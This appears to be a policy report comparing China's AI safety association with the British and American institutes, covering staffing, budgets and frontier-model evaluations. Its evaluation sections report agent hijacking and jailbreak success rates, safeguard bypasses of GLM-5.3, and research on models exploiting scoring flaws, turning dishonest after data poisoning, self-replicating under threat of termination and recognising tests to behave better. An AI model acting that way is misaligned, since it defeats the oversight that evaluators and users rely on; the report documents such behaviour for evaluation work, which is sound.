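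This record would suit either administrative work for the association or speaking for industrial development. Speaking for industry looks somewhat more likely, because Tsinghua seems to do most of the organising and MIIT's people emphasised development at the association's launch in Paris. The fullest account of the launch is *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. One speaker, Hu Guodong, who directs an MIIT laboratory on the application and evaluation of AI, talked mostly about what AI could do for farming, industry, consumers and hospitals.

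### The counterparts that researchers had picked out in 2024

CCID surprised observers partly because two of them had already listed likely candidates. In late 2024, when China still had no official institute, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest looked for Chinese organisations that foreign institutes could work with in the meantime. They published the results in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Both later wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA with Scott Singer.

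A systematic review of open sources recommended five organisations as the most promising counterparts to the British and American institutes. A counterpart had to have links to the government and do similar work, which the review divided into technical research (including evaluations), safety standards and international cooperation.

| Recommended counterpart | Recommended for | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|
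| CAICT | Evaluations | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Yes |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Standards | No |
| Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | Yes, through Tsinghua |
| BAAI | International cooperation | Yes |

Four of the five ended up in the network. IAPS said in a note added in August 2025 that the full paper had described most of CnAISDA's members. This is a good result, though China had few candidates with both government links and a record in AI safety. Elmgren and Guest were also recommending partners to foreign institutes, not forecasting what Beijing would do. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, their article introducing the study to a wider audience in the newsletter ChinaTalk, appeared while the question in its title was still open.

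TC260 wrote China's voluntary framework on AI risks, so by the study's criteria it was the obvious choice for standards. CnAISDA's network does not include it, even though TC260 has done more relevant work than any other Chinese committee and CnAISDA's Paris document calls for cooperation between standards bodies. Anyone who wants to discuss Chinese safety standards in detail therefore has to go outside the association.

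CCID, Peking University, the Institute of Automation and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are members but were not among the top five. The last two have close ties to Zeng and Yao, who had both spent years warning about advanced AI in international meetings. Elmgren and Guest had selected institutions by the work the institutions did, while whoever assembled CnAISDA seems also to have considered which scientists foreigners already knew.

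### Tsinghua as the hub

Tsinghua provides the association's contact details and many of its leading figures. The university's account of the Paris launch includes talks by six Chinese speakers, four from Tsinghua and two from MIIT bodies. CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua. More than seventy people attended the meeting, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India, Singapore, South Korea and the Netherlands.

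Singer and colleagues give several reasons for Tsinghua's position. Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to the party leadership and advise it, and Tsinghua is the country's leading university for science and engineering. American educational influences shaped its founding, and it has kept up many partnerships abroad. Before the association existed, Tsinghua already had a famous computer scientist, an adviser to China's cabinet and a former vice minister of foreign affairs, so a foreign delegation can meet all three at one university.

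These people could form a secretariat if the association ever created one. Until then, Tsinghua's prominence may lead foreigners to mistake the views of a few unusually worried professors for those of all eight members, or of the government. Still, the university is not independent of the state, because Chinese university presidents are generally party officials and research priorities stay in line with national goals.

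### The experts and the access they bring

In February 2025, CnAISDA's website listed ten experts without giving their roles, and it did not name a director. The best-known experts differ mainly in whom they can reach.

Andrew Yao brings scientific standing as the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work in a letter. Yao heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, whose undergraduate "Yao Class" trained many of the people at China's leading AI start-ups. He warns bluntly about advanced AI both in China and abroad, and told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

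Yao is also one of four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Oxford in October 2023. The others are Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. According to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, the participants signed a statement warning that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill could within a year carry out some of the cyberattacks now limited to states.

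Xue Lan has access to the government as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He leads the Institute for AI International Governance and chaired the advisory body behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. More recently, he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that describes AI safety as a global public good. Xue is well placed to explain foreign concerns in Beijing and Chinese policy abroad. As dean of the Schwarzman Scholars programme at Tsinghua, he teaches a student body that is about 80 per cent foreign, and he chaired CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

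Fu Ying, the former vice minister, has been the association's main public voice, although Singer and colleagues did not find her name on its website in 2025. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. She is a skilled advocate for China's position, and in her article on the launch she disputed Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. The argument has some merit, and it also suits China, whose companies release many of the world's leading open models.

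Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the association's link to the United Nations. He served on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI and has warned the Security Council that advanced systems might cause human extinction. In China, he sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. Though he belongs to CnAISDA, he also leads Beijing-AISI, a municipal institute and former rival that the network left out. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) names him as the programme's joint leader with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

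The website later featured two people from organisations that test models, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT, as AI Frontiers noted in October 2025. They are less famous abroad than the Tsinghua professors, but their organisations have the engineers and the test results. A foreign institute that wanted to compare methods would therefore gain more from talking to their colleagues than from hearing Yao speak again. CAICT also has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium of Chinese companies, which probably gives it considerable influence with developers.

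### Staff and budgets

Singer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the British government had set up its institute with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. The AI Security Institute has grown since then. By mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year (about $90 million at the same exchange rate) and "100+" technical staff, in addition to teams for policy, operations and strategy. It was also offering more than £15 million in research grants and had priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

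On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. The announcement gives no spending period, but if spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funds for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the British figure. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), by a group of House members, describes the congressional money as "allocated" to the center. But Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes the official statement on the spending bill as providing "up to" $10 million, which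 sets a maximum without guaranteeing any amount.

IFP does not give a headcount for CAISI, but it estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year and adds margins for overheads, outside contracts and computing. At those rates, $15 million would pay for roughly 33 people. The true number could be higher if other agencies have lent staff, or lower if the center has spent heavily on computing.

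| | UK AISI | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $90 million) | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | No budget of its own as of October 2025 |
| New money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 | None announced |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | About 33 on IFP's cost assumptions | No dedicated staff as of October 2025 |
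| Technical share | Roughly 86 to 91 per cent | No published share | Not applicable |
| Senior people from AI companies | Former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A head from Anthropic, removed after four days | Mostly academics and heads of research bodies |

The technical share of the British institute's staff is also an estimate. IFP planned for six to ten technical employees for each member of support staff, and described this ratio as in line with the British institute's.

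There is wide agreement in Washington that CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). He was answering Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law. Obernolte thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page.

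IFP reached a similar figure by costing the center's assigned tasks one by one. It estimates that doing all of them would cost at least $84 million a year, and that a reduced version, with basic evaluations and little work abroad, would cost $26 million. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 would pay for the reduced version. The administration prepared that request before Anthropic and OpenAI released models that could carry out large cyberattacks largely on their own, which IFP considers a reason to ask for more. The task-based estimate is a better guide than IFP's comparison with Britain, because a larger country does not have to spend more to evaluate a model. Under that comparison, CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

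Money also limits whom the institutes can hire. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and says senior researchers would need special arrangements to earn more. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes similar problems in Britain: frustration with rigid promotion rules, and slow security clearance that can keep experts who have not lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

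The British institute has attracted people from the leading AI companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI because of his time at Anthropic, which may discourage other researchers at AI companies from joining.

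CnAISDA still seems to lack dedicated staff and a budget. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that it had neither, and no website in Chinese. In July 2026 Tsinghua's institute described it as a network that brings together its members' resources and experts, and did not mention a secretariat or funding. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that the government supports the association. This makes the commission a somewhat likelier sponsor, though the official could have confirmed that support even if another agency provides it.

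### What each composition gains and loses

Britain's institute now has the most direct access to its country's leaders. Leung is both the prime minister's adviser on AI and a senior official of the institute. In September 2026 she also became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and his office published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day.

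MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reported in July 2026 that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, was taking over AI policy and dealings with Britain's AI institute. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of the old technology department.

CnAISDA's experts have prestige that no official in London or Washington can match. Yao has his letter from Xi, and Xue advises the cabinet. But their access is personal and depends on the leaders' interest. Nothing public suggests that the association itself can get a test result to a minister.

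Technical depth is harder to compare. The eight Chinese members may well employ more AI scientists than the British and American institutes combined, since they include two of the country's best universities and two large laboratories. But those scientists work for their own institutions, so CnAISDA can only ask for their help when a worrying model appears. UK AISI can move a team onto such a model the same day, and CAISI can do so on a smaller scale. The network form does have an advantage, because the members do not have to compete with companies for staff on civil service pay, and China gets their expertise at almost no extra cost.

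None of the three institutes is fully independent. Two of CnAISDA's main sources of expertise are also developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry, and BAAI develops advanced AI. UK AISI does not compete with the companies whose models it tests, but it needs their consent, and its senior staff once worked for some of them. British ministers seem comfortable with such ties. The AI biosecurity laboratory they announced alongside the institute's new money will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, IFP proposes a foundation through which industry and charities could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. This would ease the shortage of money, but companies could then be helping to fund the center that tests their models. CAISI's more immediate problem is political control, since the White House now informally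 oversees its senior staff.

CAISI also has the weakest continuity, as its changes of name and leadership show. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress should authorise the center in law to protect its mission from "political turnover". Britain's institute has no such law either, and in 2026 its director changed and its parent department was reorganised. It still gained funding and kept Leung, which suggests that its support does not depend on one minister.

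On paper, CnAISDA has been the most stable of the three. Its members have not changed since its launch, and Yao and Xue, who spoke in Paris, also spoke at its Shanghai meeting in July 2026. It has no budget or director to lose. But it has no permanent staff to maintain its foreign contacts, most of which Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng built over many years.

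## Who tests frontier models and what the tests found

What an institute can learn about a model depends partly on the access it has. Anyone can query a released model through its public interface, but the developer controls that interface and may filter out dangerous requests. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), testers can run the model on their own servers. A developer can also give testers a version the public does not have, such as an unreleased model or one with the filters switched off.

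The British and American institutes have worked with all of these. In 2024 they tested a model together before its release, according to NIST's list of the center's publications. CAISI's newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Energy Department's classified nuclear tests of Anthropic's models go further because the testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons, but outsiders cannot compare the results with anyone else's. The main Chinese evaluations cover models that were already available.

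### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member that also builds models, wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025) used the framework to assess 18 models, eight of them Chinese, for seven kinds of risk.

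In the framework, a red line is an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. To define a yellow line, the laboratory asks where people would use the model, who or what would pose the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. Models that cross neither line are in the green zone, where developers can deploy them as usual and keep monitoring them. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

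| Risk | Where the 18 models stood in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most |
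| Collusion between AI agents | No zone, because a single model's ability does not settle it |

In biology, the laboratory tested whether models could find errors in experimental protocols, what they knew about hazardous substances and how often they refused to answer. It said firmer conclusions would need detailed work on how an attack might unfold. It also found that newer models tended to have worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

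The main result, that no recent frontier model had crossed a red line, is limited by the choice of models. The laboratory tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the company's stronger Opus 4, which CAISI used as a reference two months later. Several of the 18 models were small or old, including a version of Meta's Llama with only 8 billion parameters. Testing such a sample can reveal a risk but cannot rule it out in the most capable models.

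The laboratory published its results, but it has no authority to restrict any developer's releases, so the developers were left to decide how to respond. Under the laboratory's rules, most of the models were persuasive enough to require controlled deployment, but the public was already using them.

### What the laboratory found in 2026

The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reports tests of 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. Its summary gives scores and possible remedies but no longer sorts the models into zones.

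The cyber test shows how such an evaluation works. The researchers gave each model a set of hacking tools and placed it in a sealed network of simulated computers. It had to find a way in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. There were 32 challenges of four kinds:

- 17 with one vulnerable computer (A)
- 7 with several computers, in most cases including some without a flaw (B)
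- 5 in which the model had to break into one computer to reach the next (C)
- 3 in which a commercial-grade firewall protected the target (D)

A model had five attempts at each challenge. It could take at most 80 steps per attempt on the single-computer challenges and 150 on the others. The researchers combined its average results on the four groups into one score:

Score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

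Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max, the best Chinese model, at 0.190. Models that could break into a single vulnerable computer often struggled once the researchers added harmless ones. None completed the hardest challenge, an attack through two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first computer but could not move on to the next.

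The published results contain a contradiction that affects the ranking. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table shows one success out of three each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and its lead over Qwen3-max shrinks by almost half. They also name ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although the table puts Moonshot's Kimi K2 and xAI's Grok-4 below it. Grok-4 solved one of the 17 simplest challenges. A score that low for a leading company's model may reflect refusals or trouble with the tools more than a lack of skill.

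The laboratory's work on loss of control has no equivalent in CAISI's published reports on Chinese models. Liu and colleagues found that adding as little as 1 to 5 per cent of flawed examples to a model's training data could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. They also studied agents, models that act on their own over many steps, as these built up their own memories and tools. Some learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored or reused unsafe tools, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. A new test of self-replication examined how models behave when short of resources and threatened with termination. CAISI has little scope for such experiments because it has been instructed to concentrate on demonstrable risks.

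### Beijing-AISI and CAICT

Beijing-AISI, Zeng Yi's institute outside CnAISDA, also evaluates models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents the institute's system for testing frontier risks. Of the paper's 21 authors, 18 also belong to a laboratory at the Institute of Automation, which is a CnAISDA member. Beijing-AISI and CnAISDA may compete for recognition, but largely the same people do their technical work, and a foreign institute could reach them through either body to discuss it.

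CAICT runs its own rounds of benchmark tests. Singer and colleagues' doubts about Chinese evaluations apply more to these tests than to those of the Shanghai researchers, who have published their scoring rules and the instructions they gave the models.

### CAISI's first reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1.

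DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones in CAISI's security tests. CAISI tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an AI agent is working on. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its rules, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

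Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had left out DeepSeek's newest release, V3.2. This is a fair objection to ranking the two countries, but less so to the security findings, since people were still using the older models. CAISI's other duties are a more lasting reason for caution, because they give it an interest in finding faults in Chinese models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking the competition with China among the center's focus areas.

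The second report, from December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American ones. The table gives some of the results as percentages of tasks solved. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking skill, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | GPQA |
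|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 86.9 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 71.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 81.3 |

CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The tie between the two models on Cybench supports this, but Kimi scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, its largest gain on any test in the report.

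### How CAISI measured an eight-month gap

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the difference between the two:

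p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into the probability that the model solves the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

DeepSeek V4 had 800 points, Opus 4.6 had 999 and GPT-5.5, the leading model, had 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI also expressed the gap in months by finding when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

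The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored within three points of GPT-5.5. It did far worse on three other tests: 32 per cent against 71 on CAISI's hacking challenges, 44 against 78 on translating programs into another language, and 46 against 79 on abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning test counted as much as all three mathematics competitions.

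CAISI's version is more credible in some ways because it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of the tests on which V4 did badly were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained the model on their answers. CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. But it had run only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest, and many alternatives to its five equally weighted subjects would also be defensible.

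Chinese state media prefer another measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Both descriptions can be accurate, because two models that each answer nearly every question in a mathematics competition differ by a few points at most, even if one is far better at attacking a computer network.

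Some of CAISI's findings have favoured the Chinese companies. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar work, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

### One American evaluation from start to finish

The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 and its weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the center works. CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website, ran the model on rented servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of the company's published scores as a check. It finished on 8 July and published the assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

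The American models reached CAISI by another route. It queried them through the companies' cloud services, and for the tests of capability it used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. The comparison even included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected defenders of computer systems. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
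|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

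CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The six-month overall gap can't be compared directly with the eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 to measure China's progress, because the two models took different tests. The results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 had done badly, and they include a hacking test that V4 never took.

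For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American companies' filters back on to test the versions the public uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result shows the model's willingness to help but not how much it could help someone make a weapon.

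GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in CAISI's tests the year before. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it, but it was still more vulnerable than the American models to tailored attacks.

In its comparison of safeguards, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service, but tested the American models with theirs. CAISI partly acknowledges this flaw, warning that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The comparison may therefore understate the safeguards for people who use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai. It overstates them for people who download the model, because they can remove the built-in safeguards that CAISI left in place.

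CAISI published this assessment and two more on Chinese models after officials reportedly told it in June to pause its public reports, so the pause did not extend to Chinese models. According to NIST's December 2026 list, all of CAISI's assessments of named models since it took that name in 2025 have been of models from Chinese developers. Some of the American government's most detailed public figures on American models appear in these assessments, only as a baseline.

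### Britain's measurements and the joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI has measured how long defenders have before an ability found only in closed models becomes available in a model anyone can download. After that, nobody can monitor the users or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the delay at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute measured in 2025.

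It used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually require ten years' experience in cybersecurity. A model gets five attempts at each task and can process up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. The second, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

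| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Closest earlier model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
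| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber skills, although they used different short tasks. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Safeguards hardly hindered its testers.

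A lag measured in months can understate the difference in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched the models from before those jumps. It was only four months behind, but it scored 21 per cent on CAISI's test of building attacks, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview.

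How much cheaper the Chinese models appear also depends on which models they are compared with. At advertised prices, one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI compared DeepSeek with a small, cheap OpenAI model and found that DeepSeek was at most 53 per cent cheaper.

UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, so they do not show how much the models could help with biological weapons or how the models behave without supervision. The network test does measure one kind of autonomy, because the model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

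Later in July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The institutes published their findings on the 23rd in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark.

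Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the test of building attacks, but it did not take full control of the target software in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

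### GLM-5.3 and the limits of testing after release

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. The company made the decision itself and did its own testing.

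CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, after the weights were out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also ran their own tests and got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose which of its own models to compare, so its figures warrant more caution than CAISI's, but they suggest that two weeks of extra work achieved little.

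Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3's cyber abilities six to seven months behind those of the leading closed models. Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute's results came out on 30 October, two months after the model became available to download.

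All these evaluators also have to consider whether a model behaves normally during a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that a research laboratory had found that Chinese models had, within a few months, become almost as likely as American ones to recognise that they were being tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described its situation as probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, which would make the results on safeguards and deception too favourable.

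In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. CAISI's job includes looking for hidden malicious behaviour, according to NIST, but the assessment of GLM-5.2 covers only capabilities, safeguards and resistance to attack. GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking therefore does not answer the committee's concern.

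### Tests for political content

The Chinese and American governments also examine what models say about politics, and a model that does well with the Chinese regulator is likely to do badly with CAISI. China's registration procedure checks that a chatbot avoids content the authorities consider sensitive. CAISI has measured how often models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and in 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did.

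CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would therefore have missed most of the censorship.

These results matter to anyone who relies on a model for news or history, but they do not indicate whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In 2025 CAISI published them in the same reports as its security findings, so readers could easily combine the two into a general verdict on Chinese AI. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have no section on political content. The Shanghai laboratory's seven categories of risk do not include it either, so on this point the technical evaluators in the two countries have moved closer together than their governments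 have.

### Can the cyber results be compared?

All three countries have published more figures on cyberattacks than on any other risk. Shanghai and CAISI tested the same model, DeepSeek R1-0528, within a few months of each other in 2025. In CAISI's tests, the model scored 35.5 per cent on Cybench, less than half of GPT-5's score, and 36.0 per cent on CVE-Bench. Shanghai placed it in the green zone for cyberattacks, along with every other model it tested.

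The results do not conflict, because CAISI compared R1-0528 with American models, while Shanghai assessed whether it was dangerous enough to need special precautions. A model may be safe or dangerous whether it is ahead of GPT-5 or far behind it, so the 35.5 per cent figure cannot be converted into a green-zone rating, or the reverse.

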